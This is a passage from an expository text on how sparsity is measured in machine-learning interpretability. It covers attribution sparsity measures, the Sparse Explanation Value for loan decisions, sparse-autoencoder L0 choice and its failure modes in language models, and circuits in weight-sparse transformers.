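LIME guarantees a short list of features, but many attribution methods give nearly every feature a nonzero score. For example, a method may score each feature by how fast the prediction changes as the feature changes, and this rate is rarely exactly zero. Counting the features in such an explanation requires a threshold below which scores are treated as zero.

Suppose a method gives the bank's ten features these shares of the total attribution: 0.50, 0.25, 0.15, 0.04, 0.02, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.005. All ten are nonzero, eight are at least 0.01, four are at least 0.03 and three are at least 0.10. An analyst could report any of these four counts as the size of the explanation.

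Graded measures take account of how large the scores are. Bhatt and colleagues use the entropy of the shares. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Sparsity*, turn entropy into an effective number of nonzeros,

2^H, where H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

and p_i is feature i's share. If k features have equal shares and the rest have none, the result is exactly k. It ranks explanations in the same order as entropy, but the numbers are easier to interpret.

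Hurley and Rickard favour the Gini index, which with the n shares sorted from smallest to largest is

1 − 2 Σ_k p_k (n − k + ½)/n.

It is zero when all the shares are equal and rises as they become more concentrated, so a high value means a simpler explanation.

The effective complexity of Nguyen and Martínez also requires access to the model. It is the smallest number of top-ranked features that an analyst must hold fixed to keep the expected error below a chosen tolerance while the other features vary. The table assumes that the features are independent, that the model adds up their effects in proportion to the shares, and that the tolerance is 1% of the variance:

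| Shares of the ten features | L0 count | Entropy (natural log) | Effective number of nonzeros | Effective complexity | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 10 | 1.38 | 4.0 | 3 | 0.70 |
| Only its three largest, rescaled to add up to 1 | 3 | 0.98 | 2.7 | 3 | 0.78 |
| Three equal shares | 3 | 1.10 | 3.0 | 3 | 0.70 |
| Ten equal shares | 10 | 2.30 | 10.0 | 10 | 0.00 |

The Gini index is nearly the same for the example as for three equal shares, although the example is more complex when measured by entropy. The Gini index also depends on the number of unused features. If the bank collected 90 more features and all of them scored zero, the index for three equal shares would rise from 0.70 to 0.97, while the other measures would stay the same. This rise makes sense if "sparse" means that only a small fraction of the possible entries are nonzero. But a reader still has three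 features to understand, so I would not use the Gini index to compare explanations with different numbers of available features.

He and colleagues developed their measure for recovering signals from noisy measurements, where many tiny coefficients can make the L0 count useless. If 90 more features each had a score of 0.0001 in the bank example, the count would rise from 10 to 100, but the effective number of nonzeros only from 4.0 to 4.3. However, the measure doesn't account for which features matter to the reader, and someone may want to know about her ethnicity even if its score is small.

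### The fewest changes that alter a decision

A rejected loan applicant may care less about the score of each feature than about what would have led to a different decision. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models*, count features in a way that reflects this. Their Sparse Explanation Value (SEV) compares the applicant with a reference, a profile of typical values that the model classifies the other way. It comes in two versions:

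- SEV⁻ is the smallest number of the applicant's features that must change to their reference values to reverse the decision.
- SEV⁺ is the smallest number of the reference's features that must change to the applicant's values to produce the applicant's decision.

To write this as a formula, let b_j be 1 if feature j has the applicant's value and 0 if it has the reference value, and call the resulting profile x_b. If f is 1 for rejection and 0 for approval, then

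SEV⁻ = min Σ_j (1 − b_j) subject to f(x_b) = 0,

SEV⁺ = min Σ_j b_j subject to f(x_b) = 1.

Both are L0 counts, but they count changes to a profile instead of coefficients in a model.

In an example from the paper, an applicant rents her home, wants a loan of more than $10,000 and has a high school education. The model rates her as high risk. The reference has a mortgage, a loan of $5,000 to $10,000 and a bachelor's degree, and the model rates it as low risk. Giving the reference the larger loan is enough to make it high risk, so SEV⁺ is 1. Making the applicant low risk takes two changes, the smaller loan and either the mortgage or the degree, so SEV⁻ is 2.

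For these three features, the model behaves as if it followed a simple rule: an applicant is high risk if the loan is large, or if she both rents and has only a high school education. This applicant meets both conditions. If the bank told her only that her loan was large enough to make her high risk, she might ask for a smaller one and be rejected again.

A model can have a higher L0 count than its explanations. Suppose the bank from the first section requires a score of 50, and the reference has an income of £50,000, no missed payments and debts of 20%. The applicant with an income of £40,000, two missed payments and debts of 30% scores 42. Changing only her missed payments to the reference value adds 12 points, which gets her approved. SEV⁻ is therefore 1, although the model has three nonzero coefficients.

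Sun and colleagues calculated both values for ordinary models that they had not designed to give short explanations. These are the averages for logistic regressions with a ridge penalty and for small neural networks:

| Prediction | Features | Logistic regression, SEV⁺ | Logistic regression, SEV⁻ | Neural network, SEV⁺ | Neural network, SEV⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan default (German Credit) | 20 | 1.00 | 1.74 | 1.04 | 1.58 |
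| Late payment on a home-equity credit line (FICO) | 23 | 1.28 | 2.76 | 1.01 | 2.83 |
| Reoffending within two years (COMPAS) | 7 | 1.04 | 1.25 | 1.01 | 1.53 |
| Income above $50,000 (Adult) | 14 | 2.27 | 1.18 | 2.97 | 1.21 |
| Death in hospital after intensive care (MIMIC) | 14 | 4.27 | 1.16 | 4.27 | 1.21 |

Most of these values are low, as Sun and colleagues say, but some are higher. In the intensive care data, more than four of a typical patient's values must be replaced with those of a high-risk patient before the model predicts death. Most patients survive, so the typical patient is probably far from the model's threshold. For boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, the average SEV⁻ on the FICO data was 3.58.

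Sun and colleagues also compared SEV⁻ with LIME's ranking of the features. They changed features to their reference values in LIME's order until a boosted-tree model reversed its prediction. On the reoffending data, this took on average about half of the seven features, while the shortest explanations used 1.1. A feature with a large LIME weight may already be close to its reference value, so changing it does little.

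Analysts can also train a model to have a low SEV. For each person with a positive prediction, Sun and colleagues find the single change that lowers the model's output most, and add a penalty if that change does not reverse the prediction. On the income data, a logistic regression with a lasso penalty had an average SEV⁺ of 1.95, and 88% of its coefficients were zero. A model trained for low SEV⁺ had an average of 1.00 and no zero coefficients. The second model is more complex by its L0 count, but its decisions have shorter explanations.

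They call the loss of accuracy from this training negligible. It was larger on the FICO data, where the neural network's accuracy fell from 72% to 67% as its SEV⁻ fell from 2.83 to 1.52. The training also changes who gets a loan, so it does more than make existing decisions easier to explain.

A bank may want to leave age out of its explanations, since nobody can change it. When Sun and colleagues excluded age and sex on the reoffending data, 34% of the positive predictions from a linear model had no explanation, because no combination of the other features reversed them. Retraining reduced this to 3%, and accuracy fell from 68% to 65%. They warn that excluding features can hide bias. If a person's age decided the prediction, an explanation that excludes age will give some other reason.

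### References that make no sense

The same team found that SEV could produce advice nobody could follow. *Improving Decision Sparsity* (Sun, Wang and Rudin, 2024) gives the example of a 21-year-old who would get a loan if her credit history were 15 years long instead of three. The explanation describes the model correctly and mentions only one feature, but no such applicant exists, because she would have needed credit at the age of six.

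They propose four repairs:

- Divide the people with the opposite prediction into clusters and use the centre of the nearest cluster as the reference.
- Let each reference value move slightly, within a range that the analyst sets, to where a shorter explanation is more likely.
- For a decision tree, use every leaf with the opposite prediction as a possible reference and find the one that requires the fewest changes.
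- If the changed profile is unlike most people with the opposite prediction, keep changing features towards the reference until it is more typical.

The last repair makes some explanations longer by design. The analyst has to decide how typical a profile must be, and Sun and colleagues admit that this threshold is hard to set.

Clustering often made the changes smaller. For boosted trees on the income data, the largest change to any one feature had a median of 18 standard deviations with a single reference and 2.4 with clusters. The average SEV⁻ rose slightly, from 1.23 to 1.39. On the FICO data, the average fell from 3.58 to 2.06, so explanations with more realistic references can also be shorter.

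The explanation for one FICO applicant depended on the reference used. With a single reference, three features had to change: an external risk score from 69 to 73, the number of satisfactory accounts from 10 to 21, and the use of revolving credit from 117% to 22%. Clustering also required three changes, but to different values. With a flexible reference, only two features had to change, the risk score to 78 and credit use to 9%. The tree method required one change, an increase from 90% to 100% in the share of accounts with no late payments. That method applies only to decision trees, so it may be explaining a different model. Its explanation is the shortest but also the least useful to the applicant, because she cannot undo a late payment.

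Moving the reference closer to the decision boundary tends to raise SEV⁻, because each change then moves the score less. Suppose the bank's reference had an income of £42,000, one missed payment and debts of 20%, which gives a score of 51. Changing the applicant's missed payments would add only six points, and she would also need the lower debt to reach 50. Her SEV⁻ would be 2 instead of 1. Sun and colleagues saw the same effect in a logistic regression on the FICO data, where moving the reference raised the average SEV⁻ from 2.76 to 4.95. SEV can change while the model's predictions stay the same, just as the number of nonzero coefficients can under different baselines.

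### How hard the shortest explanation is to find

With 23 features, there are about 145,000 ways to choose one to six of them to change. For boosted trees on the FICO data, searching these took less than a tenth of a second in 45% of cases, but one case took 69 seconds.

SEV considers only mixtures of two profiles. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, ask for explanations that hold for most people who match them. In their example, a bank approves an applicant, and it would take six of her features to guarantee that decision. An explanation that names only her income and debt ratio might leave a 2% chance that someone who matches her on both would be refused. The paper calls this chance the relevance error.

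Their linear version also shows how much each feature contributes. For an applicant with an interest rate of 8%, a low debt ratio might subtract 3 percentage points and a short credit history might add 11. They code each feature as 1 or −1 and look for coefficients w that minimise

E[¼(f(z) − f(x))² | w·z = w·x] subject to w·x = f(x) and ||w||_0 ≤ k,

where x is the applicant and z is a random input. The first constraint makes the explanation reproduce the model's output for the applicant exactly.

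In best subset selection, an analyst can check any one subset with a single regression. Here even checking one explanation is hard, because it requires averaging the model's output over every input that matches the explanation. With 30 yes/no features and an explanation that uses five, about 34 million inputs match. Koriche and colleagues prove that the problem is NP^PP-hard when the model is a neural network. NP^PP is a class of problems that combine a search with this kind of counting, and computer scientists generally believe it contains problems much harder than those in NP.

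Finding the fewest features that keep the error below a given limit is essentially as hard as finding the lowest error for a given k, because an efficient method for the first problem could solve the second by varying the limit. For explanations that only name features, earlier research found that even approximating the smallest number of features is NP-hard, both for neural networks and for decision trees, which people usually consider easy to read.

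Koriche and colleagues therefore minimise something easier, the fidelity error. This is the average squared difference between the explanation and the model over nearby inputs, also multiplied by ¼, which an analyst can estimate by sampling. Suppose each feature of a nearby input keeps the applicant's value with probability 1/(1 + e^(−σ)), where a larger σ keeps the inputs closer to her. The inputs with w·z = w·x include all those that keep her values for the k features in the explanation, so their total probability is at least 1/(1 + e^(−σ))^k. For these inputs the explanation outputs exactly f(x), so its error is the same difference between f(z) and f(x) that the relevance error measures. It follows that

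relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))^k × fidelity error.

With five features, the multiplier is 32 if each feature keeps its value half the time, which makes the bound almost useless. If each keeps its value 88% of the time (σ = 2), the multiplier is 1.9. In that case, a low fidelity error is good evidence of a low relevance error, but only for inputs close to the applicant.

LIME also minimises a fidelity error, but its surrogate need not match the model at the input it explains. Suppose a model outputs 1 only if two words are both present, and each altered copy keeps each word half the time. The best linear fit gives each word a coefficient of 0.5 and has a constant of −0.25, so it outputs 0.75 instead of 1 when both words are present. In the experiments by Koriche and colleagues, LIME sometimes had a lower fidelity error because its surrogate did not have to match the model at the explained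 input, but their methods consistently had a lower relevance error. For small and medium data sets, an exact solver proved within seconds that it had found the best explanation for the sampled inputs. It could not do so for the largest data sets, and a faster approximate method gave nearly the same relevance error.

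## Counting active units in sparse autoencoders

LIME and the Sparse Explanation Value explain a prediction through the model's inputs. Researchers who study language models also want to know what happens inside the model. A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it represents every token by a list of numbers, called the token's activations. In Gemma-2-2b, a small language model from Google, each list has 2,304 numbers. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the list as a weighted sum of a few learned directions from its dictionary. Each direction's weight is the output of one unit of the autoencoder, called a latent. L0 here usually means the average number of latents that are active (nonzero) per token.

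### More concepts than neurons

A single neuron, or position in the list of activations, often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to read the activations one neuron at a time. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names.

The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by using a combination of neurons for each concept. In a toy example from the blog Astral Codex Ten, neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". Ten thousand neurons would allow about 50 million such pairs. But a sentence about a cat on a chair would make all three neurons fire, which would falsely indicate "bread" as well.

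A combination of neurons is a direction in the space of activations. If h is the sum of the active concepts' directions w_j, each multiplied by its strength x_j, then projecting h onto the direction of concept i gives

w_i · h = x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (w_i · w_j) x_j,

when all directions have length 1. The sum on the right is interference from other concepts. It disappears if all the directions are at right angles, but a space with d dimensions has room for only d of those.

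Five concepts can be represented in two dimensions by directions 72° apart. When one concept is active with strength 1, its reading is 1, its two neighbours' readings are 0.31 and the other two are −0.81, so the active concept is easy to identify. When two concepts that are not neighbours are both active with strength 1, their readings are only 0.19, lower than the 0.62 of the inactive concept between them. Superposition therefore works only if few concepts are active at once. With thousands of dimensions the directions overlap much less, so more concepts can be active together.

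### Ways to control the count

The autoencoder computes its latents z from the activations x, and then a reconstruction x̂ from the latents:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc),

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the columns of W_dec are the directions in the dictionary. In the original version, training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ||z||_1.

This is the lasso's penalty, but the lasso works with features the analyst supplies, while the autoencoder also learns its directions. The directions usually have a fixed length. Otherwise training could halve every latent's output and double the length of its direction, which would reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

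The L1 penalty also shrinks the latents that stay active, as it does with coefficients in the lasso. TopK avoids this by keeping the K largest latents for each token and setting the rest to zero, so the analyst chooses the count directly. BatchTopK keeps the largest latents across a batch of tokens, so the average is still K per token, but the number can vary from token to token.

JumpReLU applies hard thresholding, with a separate learned threshold for each latent. The analyst controls the number of active latents through a penalty that approximates it, because the exact number stays constant under small changes and so gives no gradient for training. One version penalises tanh(4z) for each latent, which is 0.38 when the latent's output is 0.1 and almost 1 for any output above 1.

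### Why sparsity picks out directions

If the autoencoder only had to reconstruct the activations, its directions would be largely arbitrary. Imagine two concepts with directions at right angles, and tokens that each express one of them with strength 1. Rotating both directions by 45° gives another dictionary that reconstructs every token perfectly (if latents can be negative):

| | Concept directions | Rotated by 45° |
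|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Active latents per token | 1 | 2 |
| Sum of absolute values | 1 | 1.41 |
| Sum of squares | 1 | 1 |

A ridge penalty, which sums the squared coefficients, is the same for both dictionaries. The L0 count and the L1 penalty are both lower for the dictionary whose directions match the concepts.

This depends on how the concepts occur in the data. If the two concepts always appeared together, a single latent pointing halfway between them would represent both. Zhao points out that no method that only reconstructs activations could reliably separate them in that case, and concludes that an autoencoder gives a useful set of directions, not the only correct one.

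### When the count is too low

Researchers have usually treated L0 as a choice between fewer active latents and more accurate reconstruction. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue that there is a correct value and that most autoencoders have an L0 below it.

Their smallest test uses synthetic activations with five concepts. Each concept is present in 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. The first concept has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with one another. A BatchTopK autoencoder with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions exactly. With an L0 of 1.8, training moved the autoencoder away from the correct dictionary even when the researchers started it there. The latents for the other four concepts each acquired a component of the first concept, but none of one another. This component was negative when the researchers made the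 correlations negative, and absent when there was no correlation.

When a concept's own latent cannot be active, the other latents supply part of that concept, much as a regression coefficient takes on part of the effect of a correlated feature omitted from the model.

In an example from the paper, 40% of inputs contain only concept A, 40% contain both A and B, and 20% contain neither. Each concept has strength 1 when present, and only one latent may be active at a time. A latent that points exactly at A misses B whenever both are present, so the average squared error is 0.4. Tilting the latent towards B, with A and B in proportions of 0.6 to 0.4, raises the error on inputs with only A from 0 to 0.31 but lowers it on inputs with both from 1 to 0.08. The average falls to 0.15, so training selects the tilted latent over the one that points exactly at A.

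A larger test had 50 concepts and a true L0 of 11. With an L0 of 5, the trained autoencoder had a mean squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary, also with five active latents, had an error of 4.88. Researchers commonly compare reconstruction at equal sparsity, which here would lead them to reject the correct dictionary. Training with an L0 of 5 made every latent wrong, while an L0 of 18 made some wrong and left many correct. Starting too high and lowering L0 to 11 during training also gave the correct dictionary, but starting at 2 and raising it left many latents wrong.

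Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that if some inputs contain more concepts than the permitted number of latents, training can always lower the error by moving away from the correct dictionary. The proof predicts positive mixing between any concepts that occur together, even uncorrelated ones, but their experiments found no mixing between uncorrelated concepts and negative mixing between negatively correlated ones. The proof and experiments probably differ because the proof leaves out the constant b_dec. In a trained autoencoder, this constant can supply the average amount of a missing concept, so the latents only have to supply departures from that average, whose sign matches that of the correlation.

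They regard the problem as a form of feature hedging (a "feature" here is the underlying concept), which earlier research had found in dictionaries with too few latents. It matters for anyone who steers a model by adding a latent's direction to its activations. A latent for French poetry might contain a negative component of "Harry Potter", since the two rarely occur together, and nobody knows how adding that negative component would affect the model.

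### Estimating the right count

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model's activations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest looking for signs of mixing in the dictionary, by averaging the similarity of all pairs of directions:

c_dec = average of |cos(d_i, d_j)| over all pairs i < j,

where d_i is the direction of latent i. If two latents should be at right angles but each contains 0.3 of the same third concept, their cosine becomes 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 instead of 0. In the test with 50 concepts, c_dec was lowest at the true L0 of 11.

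They then trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2b at a range of L0 values. At layer 5, c_dec rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200 but hardly changed over a long range above that. At layer 12, c_dec was lowest at an L0 near 200 for BatchTopK and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU. They tested usefulness with sparse probing, which trains a simple classifier to recognise a concept from only a few latents. Performance across more than 100 probing tasks peaked near an L0 of 200, just before c_dec began to rise. Most of the published autoencoders they looked up had an L0 below 100.

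The diagnostic is better at ruling out L0 values that are clearly too low than at finding the best one, as they acknowledge. It also requires training a series of autoencoders. Its agreement with sparse probing weakens when L0 is high. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed purer than at 200 and others more mixed, so one setting may be too low for some latents and too high for others. The best L0 also depends on the size of the dictionary, and fell from 11 to 7.6 when there were only 25 latents for the 50 concepts. The measure also relies on different concepts having nearly unrelated directions. If a language model represents dogs and cats with similar directions, a correct dictionary will contain similar latents too.

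An autoencoder can have the correct L0 and still learn the wrong latents. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues made synthetic activations with 3,200 concepts in 100 dimensions and gave each autoencoder the correct L0 of 20 and the correct dictionary size. When some concepts were much more common than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% of them, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and a fourth design each recovered 7% to 9%, mostly the most common ones. All four explained about 71% of the variance. When every concept was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but BatchTopK recovered only three. This test is much harder than the one with 50 concepts, whose directions were all at right angles.

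### Latents with exceptions

A penalty on active latents can also distort concepts when one implies another. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, mention an example from earlier research, in which one latent responds to tokens that start with L and another to the token "lion". Every "lion" starts with L, so both should be active on it. If a text has 1,000 tokens that start with L and 50 of them are "lion", there are two ways to represent them:

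| | Tokens that activate "starts with L" | Tokens that activate "lion" | Total activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate concepts | 1,000 | 50 | 1,050 |
| "Lion" includes "starts with L" | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

In the second version, the direction for "lion" contains the direction for "starts with L", so the reconstruction is exactly as good with one fewer active latent per "lion". The L1 penalty also rewards the merger. If the two directions are at right angles and both concepts have strength 1, the penalty on each "lion" falls from 2 to 1.41. TopK rewards the merger indirectly, because it frees an active latent to represent something else.

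This is called feature absorption. The first latent now activates on tokens that start with L, except "lion". A researcher who reads the texts that activate it will see only words beginning with L and will probably miss the exception. If she deletes the latent to remove the model's information about first letters, the information for "lion" will remain.

Unlike hedging, absorption does not reduce accuracy. Both are possible in the example with A and B, because B never appears there without A. Hedging by tilting one latent lowered the error to 0.15, but absorption would lower it to zero by using one latent for A alone and another for A and B together.

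### Charging for the dictionary

The L0 count does not penalize adding latents to the dictionary. A dictionary with a separate direction for every token in the data would have an L0 of 1 and no error, but it would be a lookup table. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) proposes a measure based on description length, the number of bits needed to record the activations. This measure increases with the size of the dictionary and the precision of the numbers, as well as with the number of active latents.

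A simple code shows how this can reverse a ranking. Naming one of 32,768 latents takes 15 bits, and recording its value to 8 bits brings the cost to 23 bits per active latent. A dictionary of about a million latents needs 20 bits for each name, or 28 in total. If the larger dictionary lowers L0 from 50 to 45, and both reconstruct the activations equally well, the costs are:

| | 32,768 latents | 1,048,576 latents |
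|---|---|---|
| L0 | 50 | 45 |
| Bits per token for the active latents | 1,150 | 1,260 |
| Bits per token for the dictionary | 1 | 39 |
| Total bits per token | 1,151 | 1,299 |

The dictionary's size in bits is calculated by assuming that each direction has 2,304 numbers at 8 bits each, and the total is spread over 500 million tokens. The larger dictionary is simpler by the L0 count, but its description is 13% longer.

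Description length does not automatically prevent absorption. With this code, merging "starts with L" into "lion" still saves 23 bits for each "lion". A better code could use no bits to name "starts with L" when "lion" already implies it, which would reduce the saving to 8 bits. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also point out that the method can compare only autoencoders with nearly equal reconstruction error. For a dictionary of a given size, that error changes with L0, so the method cannot be used to choose L0.

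### Whether a lower count is more useful

A person can look through 40 active latents more easily than 400, but having fewer helps only if each latent means something. The sparse probing results on Gemma-2-2b suggest that latents become less useful when L0 is well below 200. There is little direct evidence on how readable latents are at different L0 values.

Korznikov and colleagues asked a question that comes before this one: whether the usual tests can distinguish a trained dictionary from a random one. They trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2b with 73,728 latents, and compared them with baselines in which some part stayed at or near its random starting values. For interpretability, a language model wrote a description of each latent from the texts that activated it most, and then used the description to predict which of 100 passages would activate it. For causal editing, the researchers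 changed latents to alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, while leaving others alone. The baselines came close on every measure:

| Measure | Fully trained | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Most of these close matches came from a baseline that was only partly random, because its directions could move during training as long as their cosine with the starting direction stayed at 0.8 or more. At that limit, a direction of length 1 has a learned part of length 0.6 perpendicular to its starting direction. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02, so the limit still allows a lot of learning.

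When the directions stayed completely random, the variance explained fell to 0.58, and causal editing scored 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for full training. These tests can therefore distinguish random directions from trained ones, but sparse probing with a single latent could not, since both scored 0.70 at an L0 of 225. With so many latents, some will match a concept by chance. This result also weakens the support from sparse probing for an L0 of about 200, although that comparison used more than one latent.

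Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite two studies from 2025 in which sparse autoencoders did worse than simpler methods trained directly on labelled examples. They suspect that a low L0 is partly the cause.

### Agreement between training runs

If an autoencoder found the model's own concepts, a second training run from a different random start should find them again. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of TopK autoencoders on the same data in the same order. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder weights and its dictionary direction both matched it to the same latent in the other run, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The runs shared 42% of 32,768 latents for Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 30% of 131,000 for the much larger Llama 3 8B.

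Some latents that appeared in only one run were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.865. A single run can therefore miss interpretable concepts, much as one breast cancer gene list missed genes that another included.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 64. They called a latent stable if a similar direction appeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it appeared in at most 5%. They also varied the method and the L0:

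| Method | L0 | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |

Both studies found that TopK runs agree more when L0 is lower, and that L1 is more stable than TopK. This is compatible with the finding that a low L0 produces wrong latents, because stable latents can still be wrong. Hedging follows the correlations between concepts, which are the same in every run, so the same wrong latents may appear in every run.

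Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable latents hardly affected the reconstruction or GPT-2's predictions, even when they removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. The unstable latents were active less often, and many responded to word fragments or punctuation. As a group, however, their directions covered nearly the same part of the activation space in every run.

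Gerasimov and colleagues show how this can happen with an invented example. They placed 80 concepts freely in 32 dimensions and confined another 20 to a single plane. Autoencoders found the 80 in almost every run, but a latent for one of the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. With 20 directions in a plane, neighbours are on average only 18° apart, so they are nearly interchangeable and sparsity gives little reason to prefer one set of directions over another. The runs found the same plane but different directions within it. The researchers say this mechanism could explain unstable latents in language models, but they do not claim it explains all of them.

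Comparing latents between runs can reveal a failure that testing their written descriptions does not. When the researchers trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, few latents were stable between runs, but many latents had descriptions that predicted their activity well.

### A different count for each input

TopK gives a page number and a dense legal argument the same number of active latents. Yao, Zhang and Du (2025), in *AdaptiveK*, let the number depend on the text. They asked a language model to rate the complexity of 250,000 passages from 0 to 10, for qualities such as vocabulary, syntax and density of ideas. They then trained a ridge regression to predict the rating from the activations of each passage's last token. For the smallest model they tested, its predictions had a correlation of 0.72 with the ratings. The autoencoder converts the predicted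 complexity into a count,

k = k_min + (k_max − k_min)/(1 + e^(−s(u − 0.5))),

where u is the complexity rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and s sets how steeply the count rises. With limits of 20 and 320, a text of middling complexity gets 170 active latents.

Yao and colleagues report that AdaptiveK has lower reconstruction error than seven other designs at similar sparsity. The seven did not include JumpReLU, which already lets the count vary between inputs. They trained on only the last token of each passage. The main evidence that the latents are easier to read is a set of examples. In one, a biomedical passage, AdaptiveK responded to technical terms, while TopK also responded to words like "been".

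Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's results make lower reconstruction error hard to interpret, because mixing concepts can also lower it. A text's complexity is also only a rough guide to how many concepts it contains. A shopping list of 30 unrelated things is easy to read but may contain more concepts than a difficult sentence in a philosophy book.

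## Training a language model with few nonzero weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained language models in which nearly all the weights are zero. They reasoned that with so few connections, training would have little room to spread one concept over many neurons, so people could follow a prediction from neuron to neuron. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, leaves the language model unchanged and learns a sparser description of its activations.

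OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes sparse models that resemble GPT-2 and predict the next token of Python code. Each neuron in these models connects to a few dozen others, rather than the thousands typical of an ordinary network of this type.

### Keeping only the largest weights

As in ordinary training, each step first adjusts every weight slightly in a direction that should reduce the prediction error. The program then keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero.

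Suppose a matrix has five weights, of which only two may be nonzero. After an adjustment they are 0.50, −0.31, 0.28, 0.04 and −0.02. The program keeps 0.50 and −0.31 at their full values, as in hard thresholding, and sets the other three to zero. Those three can become nonzero again because the next adjustment applies to them too. If the second weight later shrinks to −0.10 and an adjustment moves the third from 0 to 0.12, the program keeps the third and sets the second to zero.

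Gao and colleagues tightened the limit on nonzero weights gradually, usually over the first half of training. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero by the end of training. They also tried penalising a smooth approximation to the L0 count, but the resulting models predicted slightly worse at every level of sparsity.

They also limited activations, keeping the largest quarter at each point in the network and setting the rest to zero. A sparse autoencoder with 200 active latents out of 32,768 is much sparser, with only 0.6% active. Some activation sparsity improved the balance between capability and readable circuits, but too much made it worse.

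One part of the model stays dense, a table that scores every possible next token given only the current one. The limit on nonzero weights does not apply to this table, which has about 4.2 million entries for a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens. Gao and colleagues included it so that the sparse weights would not have to store common pairs of tokens. Each entry concerns a single pair, so the table is easy to interpret despite its size.

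### Measuring the size of a circuit

Even a sparse model has too many weights for anyone to read, so Gao and colleagues measured how much of the network a single simple behaviour requires. They wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of a piece of Python code. In one task it must choose the quotation mark that closes a string, and in another it must work out whether a variable holds a set or a string.

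For each task, an algorithm searches for the smallest part of the network that still performs well. This part is called a circuit, and it consists of nodes and edges. A transformer keeps a list of activations for each token, which every layer reads from and adds to. Each position in the list is a residual channel. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

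The algorithm removes a node by freezing it at its average value over ordinary code. It chooses which nodes to keep by minimising

task loss + c × number of nodes kept,

where c is the penalty for each node. This is the same kind of objective as the one for the seizure score, with nodes in place of features. The usual target was a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct continuation.

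Gao and colleagues measure interpretability mainly by the number of edges in these circuits, averaged over the tasks with a geometric mean. A sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those of a dense model that predicted Python about equally well. Freezing the nodes in each circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact badly damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary for the tasks as well as sufficient.

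For a model with a fixed total number of weights, allowing fewer nonzero weights made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Enlarging the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made the circuits smaller and the predictions better. The larger model can place its nonzero weights in more positions. As with a larger autoencoder dictionary, this lengthens the model's description without raising the L0 count. Recording the positions takes about 8.1 bits per nonzero weight when one weight in 100 is nonzero, and about 11.4 bits when one in 1,000 is.

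Training on more data improved the models' predictions but generally made the circuits larger. A researcher who wants small circuits may therefore prefer to stop training early.

### How a model closes a string

In Python, a string that opens with a double quotation mark must close with one, and the same goes for single marks. In the models' vocabulary, the opening mark forms one token with the bracket before it, as in `("` or `('`. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it works in four steps:

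1. The token's initial list of numbers indicates which opening mark it contains.
2. Two neurons in the first layer process this information. One is positive for either mark, so it detects that a string has opened. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
3. In a later layer, an attention head lets the last token draw on earlier tokens. It uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output from there.
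4. A positive copy makes the closing token with a double mark more likely, and a negative copy favours the one with a single mark.

The attention head divides its weight among the earlier tokens in proportion to e raised to each token's score. Suppose the opening mark has a score of 8 and 50 other tokens have scores of zero. The opening mark then gets e⁸/(e⁸ + 50), or 98%, of the weight. With these invented numbers, the circuit computes:

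| | Double mark | Single mark |
|---|---|---|
| Detector neuron at the opening mark | 1 | 1 |
| Type neuron at the opening mark | 1 | −1 |
| Attention to the opening mark | 98% | 98% |
| Value copied to the last token | 0.98 | −0.98 |

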